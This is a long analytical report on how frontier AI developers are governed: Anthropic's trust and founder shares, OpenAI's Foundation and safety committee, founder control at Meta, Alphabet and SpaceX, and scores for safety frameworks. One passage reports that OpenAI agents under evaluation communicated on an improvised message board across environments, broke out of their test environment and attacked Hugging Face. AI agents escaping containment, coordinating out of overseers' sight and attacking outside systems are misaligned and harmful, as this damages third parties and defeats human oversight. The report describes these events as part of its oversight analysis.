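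According to KSL, the charter also requires directors to follow the provisions on public benefit even if the Class T share passes to a holder who is not bound by Anthropic's mission. This is a weak safeguard by itself, since directors of a public benefit corporation have wide discretion over how they balance its aims.

By early October 2026, according to loops, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, the voting agreement or the investors' rights agreement. The trust appears to be a party to the voting agreement, which might oblige it to appoint directors in certain ways. The investors' rights agreement might give investors powers of their own. loops expected that the listing might make some of these documents public. Companies have to file their important contracts when they list, though accounts of Anthropic's prospectus have concentrated on the share classes. Founder LLC's internal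 agreement also matters because it would set out how members join, vote and leave, but Delaware does not require an LLC to file its agreement with the state.

### The board before and after the listing

Before the listing, common shareholders elected two of the seven directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Investors with voting preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust filled the other four seats with Reed Hastings (a co-founder of Netflix), Chris Liddell (a former White House official), Vas Narasimhan (the chief executive of the drug company Novartis) and Jay Kreps. loops inferred by elimination that the trust had chosen Liddell.

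Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The certificate let the chief executive break ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. During the vacancy, Dario Amodei and the other two directors elected by shareholders could therefore have outvoted the trust's three directors, even though the trust had the right to fill most of the board's seats. Nothing suggests that the board ever split this way.

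Narasimhan joined in mid-April and Kreps left the following month, so the trust's directors held four seats only briefly. If loops is right about Liddell, the trust had a working majority for only a few weeks in the three years after its creation. Anthropic's planned gradual phase-in explains part of the wait, but not the empty seat, which the trust itself had the power to fill.

Press accounts of the new charter do not mention the tie-break. If it remained in force after the listing, every vacancy among the trust's directors strengthens the chief executive, who would then need the votes of only two other directors. A charter could prevent this by having tied motions fail, or by letting the trust's remaining directors cast the missing vote until the trust fills the seat.

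Since the listing, the trust and Founder LLC together can elect every director. The investors who chose Razavi have so lost their separate say over a seat, and the founders have gained control of every seat the trust does not fill. Daniela Amodei chairs the board, according to Financial Express, and Hastings is the lead independent director, a role that usually involves leading the outside directors' meetings held without management.

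The safety and risk committee consists of Liddell and Narasimhan. Both appear to owe their seats to the trust, which puts some distance between the committee and the founders. Neither built his career in AI, and Narasimhan runs a large drug company, so both probably rely heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell them. The committee's authority is less secure than the trust's, because boards normally appoint and change their own committees by an ordinary vote. A majority of the board could therefore replace either member without asking the trustees.

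Once the Class F share is gone, directors will divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. KSL notes that companies once used this structure to resist hostile takeovers and that large American companies have mostly abandoned it. A buyer of most of the Class A shares would need at least two annual elections to replace the directors that shareholders elect.

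The staggered terms could also slow the trust, since Delaware's default rule for staggered boards allows directors to be removed only for cause. Unless Anthropic's charter preserves the trust's power to remove its directors without cause, trustees who had lost confidence in all four of their directors might wait two years or more to replace them.

### The smallest group that decides

The table shows the smallest group of people who can decide each matter if everyone with a vote takes part. It assumes seven directors and a trust that acts by majority. Majority rule is likely, but confirming it would require the trust agreement, which is unpublished.

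| Decision | Who votes | Smallest deciding group |
|---|---|---|
| A general shareholder vote, with seven members in Founder LLC | Founder LLC | Four founders |
| The same vote, with three members left | Founder LLC | Two founders |
| Electing or removing most directors | The trust | Three trustees |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | Four directors |
| Merging the company | The board, then shareholders | Four directors and four founders |

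Trustees and founders can each block a merger. The trustees cannot vote on it, but they can replace directors who favour it, and the founders can vote it down. A controlling party that wanted to sell the company against its mission would have to win over both groups, so this is probably the best protected of the five decisions.

The chief executive has less protection. Three trustees can elect four directors who are willing to dismiss him, and the founders' 50.1% gives them no vote on his dismissal. But the founders also hold many of the company's senior technical and executive jobs. If most of them threatened to leave, the new directors might face the same choice OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

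The table leaves out releases because management normally decides them, so the smallest group that can decide one is however many managers the company's policy requires.

### Arguments over the structure

The company first justifies founder control as protection from investor pressure. A safety decision can cost money, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure may lead it to act against shareholders' financial interests. If the public controlled the general vote, a fund manager who disliked a delayed release could campaign to replace some of the directors, but such a campaign would fail with the founders in control. The company describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

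The same insulation also protects the founders from shareholders who want more caution. The Straits Times reports that Meta for years resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the concerns. Anthropic's founders may well listen to such proposals, but they will be able to defeat them, and the investors who make them cannot change the result.

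Anthropic can also point out that power does not rest with one person. Someone seeking control of SpaceX, whose recent listing concentrated power in Elon Musk, needs to win over only him. Winning over four of Anthropic's seven members is harder to do without the others noticing. The difference is smaller if the person applying pressure is already a member. A chief executive who is a member needs only three others, all of whom work at a company he runs.

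The trustees have no financial interest in the company, which is probably its best point, but the same is not true of the directors they elect. Hastings holds 9,410 shares, and a donor-advised fund he set up has expressed non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million more, according to Financial Express, which also reports a proposed $3 million purchase by Liddell. Profits in a donor-advised fund go to charity, so the larger sum may matter less to Hastings than its size suggests. Liddell's purchase is more awkward because he is one of the two members of the safety and risk committee.

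Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run the company for as long as the Class F share lasts, and that the trust looks like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety. The trust's membership gives some support to his second point. Anthropic describes the trustees' expertise as including AI safety, but the four serving in October came from global health, national security, economics and physics. A reasonable reply is that trustees mostly choose directors, which calls for judgement about people, and that outsiders are less likely to have friends at the company or go on to work there. Trustees might still find it hard to recognise when a director was too lenient about test results.

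The trustees also depend on management for most of what they know about Anthropic's models. An outside review would help, if the trust has the right to request one and uses it. But trustees have to suspect a problem before they ask for a review, and a well-written report from management may give them no reason to suspect one.

Critics also object to Daniela Amodei's seat on the committee that handles board nominations. The objection is weaker for the seats that the founders' share fills, because the founders would decide those anyway. It is stronger if the trust takes its candidates from the committee's lists, or if the committee also recommends who sits on the safety and risk committee, as nominating committees often do. She would then help choose the people who review her own management's decisions. A trust that ran its own search for directors could largely avoid the problem, but it would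 fill its seats more slowly.

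## Governing documents: OpenAI's two boards and its safety committee

At OpenAI, as at Anthropic, a separate body elects the company's directors. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation elects the board of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also vote on that board.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) recounts that OpenAI changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to. Both agreed in October 2025 not to object, in return for written commitments.

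### What the attorneys general obtained

The fullest public text is a signed memorandum between the California Attorney General (2025) and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation holds a special class of company shares, Class N. While it does, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares or amend its charter in ways that particularly harm the Foundation's rights.

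The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. The Foundation's control is less secure, because its board may give up the Class N shares. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to the loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the change, but the memorandum does not explicitly allow the attorney general to veto it. Six of the eleven Foundation directors could therefore vote to end the Foundation's control, and an attorney general who objected would probably have to persuade a court that the directors had breached their duty to the mission.

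Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. If each share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares must support it. Microsoft would have to agree, along with holders of about 84% of the remaining shares.

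That is a high bar, and only the Foundation can appoint replacements. But investors could remove three of the nine directors in a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that they would use this power against directors who seem too attached to the mission.

A stock-market listing would make it easier for other shareholders to carry out a removal the Foundation opposed. If new shares reduced the Foundation's stake to 20%, the removal would need about 83% of the other shares instead of 90%. OpenAI submitted confidential listing papers in June but had not decided when to list (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Its president, Greg Brockman, has said he thinks it will be ready to list in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, which relays Reuters.

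The Foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that this power and the safety committee's contractual rights would continue after a stock market listing. Like Anthropic, OpenAI might qualify as a controlled company, but the memorandum would still require a majority of independent directors and fully independent audit, pay and nominations committees.

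### What directors may weigh

On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. The same rule applies to members of the Safety and Security Committee, which is a committee of the Foundation's board.

The scope of "safety and security" is unclear. OpenAI has not published its interpretation, according to Not For Private Gain, and the contract that sets out the committee's rights is not public. The phrase surely covers a model release, but a cut in the testing budget or the dismissal of a safety researcher could pass as an ordinary spending or staffing decision, in which directors are allowed to consider profit.

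The mission also leaves room for argument. A director could sincerely believe that a fast release benefits humanity because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. The Foundation's stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, so a delay that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost the charity about $2 billion, twice the $1 billion minimum it had planned to spend in a year. A director who thinks the Foundation's grants do a lot of good might count that as a loss to the mission, which would bring shareholder value back into a safety decision.

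The Foundation will receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this could bias the committee towards speed.

### Nine directors on two boards

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from late 2026, correctly counts two of the Foundation's eleven directors as having no vote on the company's board. At the restructuring, the Foundation had eight directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (the chief executive). All except Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also became directors of the company.

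In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added two people to both boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September. The Foundation announced him as a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both. These additions bring the total to eleven directors, of whom Kolter and Christiano have no vote on the company's board.

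Christiano's appointment meets the Delaware commitment, which required at least two directors to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. California's wording is less clear. In it, OpenAI promises that "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair, will serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI's page had described a second director who would "transition" to that role. Read literally, this could mean that a sitting director had to leave the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* treats the promise as met, if barely. The difference matters because appointing a newcomer adds a director who serves only on the Foundation's board but doesn't reduce the number who serve on both. The two boards shared seven directors when OpenAI signed, and now share nine.

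Altman is the only one of the nine who works for OpenAI. The company's board decides whether its other members have relationships that could compromise their judgement. According to Not For Private Gain, Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI partner and that D'Angelo owns equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. These four and Altman make up five of the nine, enough to pass a vote on the company's board.

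Some of these ties are more worrying than others. OpenAI's business may greatly affect the value of a stake in a supplier, whereas a bank that buys AI tools can buy them elsewhere and has its own reasons to want them safe. None of them shows that a director's vote is captured.

### What two votes can do

The table assumes that everyone attends and that each board decides by simple majority, Delaware's default.

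| Decision | Who votes | Votes needed | What Kolter and Christiano can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing or removing a company director | The Foundation's eleven directors | Six | Succeed with four others |
| Giving up the Class N shares | The Foundation's eleven directors | Six | Block it with four others |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The company's nine directors | Five | Attend, but not vote |
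| Removing a director by shareholder vote | Shareholders | Two thirds of the votes | Nothing |
| Halting a release | The Safety and Security Committee | Depends on its size | Vote as two of its members |

The two votes matter most when the other nine directors are divided. If the nine split five to four, Kolter and Christiano can join the four and win six to five, but they cannot change the result if the nine vote together.

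Suppose the Foundation's board is deciding whether to replace company directors who have ignored a danger, and Kolter and Christiano are certain to vote for it. If each of the other nine directors has an independent 20% chance of joining them, the motion passes 8.6% of the time, compared with 1.2% if Kolter and Christiano also had a 20% chance each. If the chance is 50% instead, the motion passes 74.6% of the time, compared with 50%. The 20% and 50% chances are invented, and some of the directors voting are among those the motion would remove.

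Either of the two can force the Foundation's board to meet by refusing to sign a written consent, which must be unanimous. They can't do this at the company, where their signatures aren't needed.

Observers can still learn a great deal. The memorandum entitles the committee's chair to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and to receive the information directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on safety. It guarantees this access to the chair, currently Kolter, but not to a second observer, so Christiano's access may depend on the terms the company has given him.

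### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano is unusually well qualified to question a safety report. While working at OpenAI, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's judgements. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human interests. He later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models.

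Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, while stressing that these are subjective estimates. He described his joining the board as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and said that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

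He will keep advising the government, but in that role he will recuse himself from matters concerning OpenAI and from model evaluations, according to *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA en su junta directiva*, an account of a TechCrunch report by the Argentine outlet Cadena 3. The recusals prevent him from evaluating a company he helps to oversee, and he can still vote at the Foundation. However, the government loses his advice on one of the developers he knows best.

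On the committee, Christiano is less likely to make the same errors as directors who depend on the staff's summaries. How much this helps depends on whether the others defer to him on technical questions. They may also easily discount him as the member who always worries. Christiano wrote that the committee's other members, the board and the leadership were taking the risks seriously.

### What the committee can stop

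When OpenAI (2024) created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members. The committee only made recommendations to the full board. The memorandum says the chair cannot be a director of the company but sets no such condition for the other seats, so it would not by itself prevent a chief executive from holding one.

Only Kolter and Christiano currently qualify as chair. To replace Kolter with anyone other than Christiano, the Foundation's board would have to recruit a director from outside or take one off the company's board. This gives the chair some protection, though a majority of the Foundation's directors could probably change the committee's membership.

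The committee has two powers over a release. The memorandum required a contract between the company and the Foundation to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can also require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's policy.

As on Anthropic's two-member committee, a doubter can more easily block an approval than order a halt. On a committee of four, where three votes carry a motion, Kolter and Christiano could block an approval alone but would need a colleague's vote to order a halt. On a committee of five, they would need one colleague's vote to do either. The memorandum does not fix the committee's size. For the committee's powers, it refers to a September 2024 board resolution, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish.

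The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum also provides that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so taking that power away would probably breach the agreement even if the Foundation gave notice.

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. The delays are some evidence that the committee is not captured, but Not For Private Gain notes that the public does not know when or why the committee asked for either formal delay. The lack of resistance might mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has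 not yet asked for a major sacrifice.

The committee also seems to have less help than it could get. Its members are part-time directors. The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to research, models and employees free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. In principle, the committee could therefore borrow a team of testers to repeat a disputed test. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence by September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

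### From the advisory group to the committee

The Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group, a group of employees, responsible for identifying threats, deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and judging whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group then recommends a decision to management, which makes the final choice.

The committee reviews the result, and Cadena 3 reports that it makes the final decision on releases. However, the Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and by September 2026 it still did not mention the committee's power to halt a release that meets the policy's thresholds. It also had no instructions for staff on what to send the Foundation's committee or how long before a launch to send it.

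In May 2026 OpenAI also published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. *Not For Private Gain* calls the framework a weaker version of the older policy, because it mostly covers models released to outsiders and does not give the advisory group the same responsibilities. The newer framework has more legal force than the older policy, because OpenAI faces penalties under California law for breaking it.

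The release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began in September 2026, strained this process. OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training and evaluation as the model approached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in the framework. The framework specified no safeguards for critical models, and OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI then classed Astra as critical without having made the update. Anyone voting on the release would have had to judge new safeguards without a written standard.

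The public accounts do not include a committee vote on Astra. Cadena 3 names Astra as an example of a release on which the committee has the final decision, but gives no count, date or reasons. The committee may have approved Astra unanimously, approved it over a dissent, or not objected. The memorandum does not require the committee to publish its votes.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would slow its training while it adopted new safeguards, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. Not For Private Gain attributes both decisions to the company and does not report whether the committee requested the pause or approved the restart. The memorandum covers the development of models as well as their deployment, so the committee could have claimed a say in both decisions.

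Releases may not even be the most dangerous decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The warning signs came earlier, while OpenAI was still training and testing the models:

- In May a team noticed that agents from separate environments were communicating on a message board they had improvised.
- On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
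- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server.
- On 7 July OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations after patching the server.

Employees made these choices, and a vote on the eventual release would have come too late to affect them. Not For Private Gain does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier breaches. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack. California's attorney general is also investigating, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and can ask what the committee knew.

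### Three dismissals and a letter

Employees who see such warning signs could tell the committee directly. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. The following week they wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns.

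Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models. He and Balesni also worked on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. Wang helped lead the writing of safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The company's reasons appear in the letter only as allegations that the three dispute. They denied leaking information about less monitorable model designs to the press. Korbak and Balesni said their contacts with outside organisations were part of their jobs and followed the norms of the time. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she accidentally opened a sensitive message, reported it within minutes, and had already asked IT to remove her access. The three had also heard rumours about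 a shared board-level memo, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

An employer can have good grounds to dismiss people for sharing confidential material or reading an executive's email, and the letter alone is not enough to establish whether OpenAI had them. In the letter, Balesni also wrote that he had discussed his work on monitorability with board members and senior executives, so at least one researcher had been in direct contact with the people who vote. If that contact is ordinary, the committee does not depend entirely on management's reports.

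Staff have less reason to use this channel if they cannot tell which conversations will get them fired. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to give outside evaluators lasting access. They also reported that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about pacing AI development, which suggests that employees will still speak up in large numbers. A single employee would find it harder to tell the committee that a particular test result is missing from the board papers, because management can often work out who spoke.

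The Foundation's right of access to employees should let committee members question the people who ran a test without their managers in the room and without waiting for someone to come forward. Tirole's model of collusion suggests this would help, because a bad result is harder to suppress when several people can show it to someone outside the chain of command. No public record shows whether the committee does this.

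### One group of directors or two

OpenAI says shared directors keep the mission and commercial success together and "avoid fragmented governance". This argument is reasonable. Directors who attend the company's meetings know its products, contracts and finances, which a separate Foundation board would learn about mainly from management's summaries. They can also act on both boards in a day. With separate boards, a chief executive could play them against each other, or the company could lose weeks in an emergency while they argued. Outsiders might also misjudge how staff and investors would react, as OpenAI's directors did when they dismissed Altman in 2023.

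Not For Private Gain objects that the same people have different duties in each role. As Foundation directors they must serve the mission, while as company directors they must also consider the shareholders on most subjects. The memorandum requires annual training in handling the two sets of duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers. The group thinks that even conscientious directors would struggle to separate the roles, and that if their main loyalty is to the company, the Foundation's power over the company's board means little.

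Shared directors also weaken the second vote, even if they are honest. Suppose a release needs a simple majority on both boards, each director judges correctly 70% of the time, and each of the nine shared directors votes the same way on both boards.

| Arrangement | Bad releases that pass | Good releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The company's nine directors alone | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Both boards, nine directors shared | 6.3% | 11.4% |
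| Both boards, no directors shared | 0.8% | 16.9% |

The bottom row assumes eleven Foundation directors whose errors are unrelated to those of the company directors. Real outsiders who read the same reports would do worse, so a separate board would help less than the table suggests. It would also block more good releases. Still, the two unshared votes achieve only a modest part of what a separate board could.

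Not For Private Gain also worries that the shared directors can keep themselves in office. As Foundation directors, the nine vote on whether they stay on the company's board, and the Class N shares make it hard for other shareholders to replace them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering such powers in early 2025 to fend off an unsolicited takeover by Musk. Citing that report, the group warns that the main effect of these powers could be to strengthen the directors against large investors such as Microsoft. That protects the mission if the directors would resist investors who wanted riskier releases. It is a problem if the directors themselves favour riskier releases, because they would then be the controlling party, and the Foundation's vote would mostly confirm what they had already decided at the company.

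The overlap between the boards would matter less for releases if the Safety and Security Committee does approve each one, because the two directors who sit on only one board are both on the committee. It would still matter for who runs the company, who sits on the committee and whether the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, since the nine shared directors can outvote the other two on all of these.

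## Governing documents: developers controlled by their founders

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate body that elects most or all of the company's directors. Three of their largest competitors have no such body: Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI. At all three, founders hold shares that carry ten votes each, while the public buys shares with one vote or none.

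### Votes and ownership

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chair and chief executive, held 60.8% of the votes in April 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a company sends shareholders before its annual meeting. He controls about 342 million of Meta's 2.54 billion shares, or 13.5%.

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder who owns a fraction b of all the shares has 10b / (1 + 9b) of the votes. This is more than half when b is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. Zuckerberg could sell nearly a third of his shares and still hold a majority of the votes, provided the shares he sold became one-vote shares.

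Alphabet's two founders have a majority of the votes only when combined. Larry Page has 27.4% and Sergey Brin 25.3%, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of the company's filings. Their ten-vote shares are about 3.2% and 3.0% of the company. They can also own non-voting shares, and PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* reports that backers of a proposal for equal votes put the pair's total ownership at no more than about 11%. If Page and Brin disagreed, whichever of them won about half of the remaining votes would prevail.

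Before SpaceX's 2026 listing, Musk held 12.3% of its one-vote shares, 93.6% of its ten-vote shares and 85.1% of the total vote, according to investingLive (2026). These percentages are consistent only if the company had about 0.86 ten-vote shares for every one-vote share, which would mean he owned roughly half the company. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) gave lower figures in April, about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes. An amended prospectus in June showed that he would hold more than 82% of the votes after the offering, according to JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026).

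| Company | Founder | Share of votes | Share of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | About 13.5% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% together | About 6% in voting shares, perhaps 11% in all |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Elon Musk | Over 82% | Between about 42% and 50% before the listing |

xAI came to SpaceX with the social network X, with which it had already merged, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) recounts. SpaceX's charter also lets Musk run businesses that compete with it, according to Fortune (2026). He could in principle start another AI developer, and SpaceX's other shareholders would have little say in the matter.

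### Directors who owe their seats to a founder

Eleven of Meta's twelve directors pass Nasdaq's independence test, although a controlled company does not need an independent majority. Six of the eleven help run companies that buy advertising from Meta, including eBay, Stripe and DoorDash, and Meta pays three of those companies for services. The board considered these ties and decided that none would interfere with a director's judgement. That may well be right, since the sums are probably small for companies of that size.

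Peggy Alford chairs the Meta board committee that nominates directors and approves Zuckerberg's pay. From 2017 to 2019 she was chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation he founded with his wife. That job ended years ago and was not at Meta, so it does not disqualify her under Nasdaq's test for director independence.

Meta's lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, can add items to the board's agenda and call special meetings without Zuckerberg's consent. These powers address one route of capture, control over what reaches a vote. But Kimmitt needs Zuckerberg's votes to keep his seat, and Zuckerberg could replace the directors if the board ordered something he strongly opposed.

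Seven of Alphabet's ten directors are independent and its chair is not the chief executive, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Alphabet and Meta each set up a board committee on risk in 2025, and Alphabet's met once that year and Meta's twice. A new committee will naturally have met only a few times, but AI developers can release several models in six months.

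Musk elects most of SpaceX's directors as long as he holds a majority of the votes carried by its ten-vote shares, according to the company's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus. He elects the rest as long as he holds a majority of all votes. If new share issues took him below half of the total vote, he would still choose most of the board.

A founder can also hold extra votes on the board. Press reports in 2025 said that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had a director's vote at Thinking Machines Lab, the private AI developer she led, that outweighed the votes of all the other directors combined. A founder with this much voting power does not need to capture or replace other directors, because they can advise the founder but not outvote them.

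Those reports date from the company's early fundraising, and later investors could have bargained for a change, so the arrangement may no longer apply. Delaware allows weighted votes for directors only if the charter grants them, and anyone can order a copy of a charter from the state. If Thinking Machines Lab is a Delaware corporation, its current charter would show whether the arrangement is still in place.

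### A vote recounted without the founder

On 27 May 2026 Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group. The proposal asked Meta for a yearly report on the risks of using improperly obtained data to develop AI, and on how the company reduces them. The board opposed it, saying Meta's existing privacy reviews and disclosures were enough.

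Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists 503.7 million votes for and 4,446.9 million against. Zuckerberg controls 3,418.9 million votes. If he cast them all against, other shareholders cast the remaining 1,028.1 million votes against.

| | For | Against | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported result | 503.7 million | 4,446.9 million | 10.2% |
| Without Zuckerberg's votes | 503.7 million | 1,028.1 million | 32.9% |

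The recount assumes that the ten-vote shares were voted against the proposal, because Meta does not publish results by share class. Investors led by the Illinois state treasurer want it to, and they point out in a filing hosted by ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, that ownership figures are not the same as class-level results. The assumption is safe here, though, because nearly all the ten-vote shares were present at the meeting and Zuckerberg chairs the board that opposed the proposal.

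Two thirds of the other votes also went against it, so Zuckerberg's votes did not decide this question, though they did decide others. *Meta AGM Results*, a recount of the whole ballot by the blogger corpgov, puts support for moving to one vote per share at 85.2% without Zuckerberg's votes, compared with the reported 26.5%. Support for publishing results by share class rises from 20.1% to 64.7%. John Elkann, a director who missed more than a quarter of his meetings in 2025, kept his seat with 82.7% of the vote but would have had 44.6% without Zuckerberg's votes.

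The answer also depends on whose votes are excluded. The same group's proposal on AI data won 12.2% at Alphabet in June. The data vendor's analysis excludes all ten-vote shares and puts support at 37.6%. Excluding only Page's and Brin's votes gives about 31%. The gap is wider for the proposal to give each share one vote, where support is 95.9% by the vendor's method and about 79% if only the founders' votes are excluded. The true figure depends on how the other holders of ten-vote shares voted, which Alphabet does not disclose.

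The remaining votes are not independent either. Two fund managers, BlackRock and FMR (the parent of Fidelity), could together vote about 271 million Meta shares, according to ownership reports from 2024 and 2025. If both opposed the AI proposal, switching to support it would have raised apparent support among outside shareholders in the recount from a third to 50.6%. Many smaller funds also follow the recommendations of the same two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis.

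Support can also change quickly. Backers of a 2025 proposal about hate on Meta's platforms calculated that it won more than 46% of the votes excluding Zuckerberg's, according to a filing hosted by ICCR (2026). In 2026 a proposal on antisemitism and hate won 21.3% on the blogger's recount. The two proposals may have been worded differently, but a drop of this size suggests some large holders or their advisers changed their minds together.

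Other investors side with management based on their own judgment. NBIM, which manages Norway's state oil fund, voted against a proposal for Alphabet to report on its climate goals as AI raises its energy use. Its stated policy is not to support such proposals when a company has no significant gaps in how it manages or reports the risk. NBIM's vote was considered rather than captured, though it must judge those gaps largely from what the company discloses.

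A recount like this is most useful for showing what outside shareholders want from the company as owners. Like a majority-of-the-minority vote, it leaves out everyone who owns no shares. The proposal also asked only for a report, so the 32.9% result is weak evidence of how the same investors would vote on delaying a profitable model.

### Tesla's vote on investing in xAI

Musk is also chief executive of Tesla, where he holds far less than half of the votes. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders voted on a shareholder's proposal that the board authorise an investment in xAI, which Musk controlled. About 1.06 billion votes were for it and 916 million against, with 473 million abstentions.

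Of the votes cast for or against the proposal, 53.6% were in favor. Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, which lowered the figure to about 43%, so the proposal failed. The vote was only advisory, and in January 2026 Tesla announced that it had agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI. SpaceX bought xAI soon afterwards.

Tesla's directors had the legal power to make the investment, and more shareholders had favoured it than opposed it. But the other shareholders' views matter most on deals like this one, an investment in a company controlled by Tesla's own chief executive, and Tesla did not make the deal conditional on their approval. Holders of nearly a fifth of the participating shares had abstained, and the board could interpret their abstentions as it chose.

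### Twelve safety frameworks

Where a founder controls the shareholder vote, the company's published safety policy is one of the few written limits on what it releases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

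Stelling and colleagues did the scoring at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI developers' risk management. They drew 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and scored each of the twelve policies on every criterion, giving 780 scores. For each score they published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A developer that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

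The gap between the median score and the score for a combination of the best practices was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who checks them. The median was 20%, and the combined best practices scored 75%. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues concluded that independent oversight mechanisms were largely absent, and that most policies did not make clear who could make the final decision or veto it.

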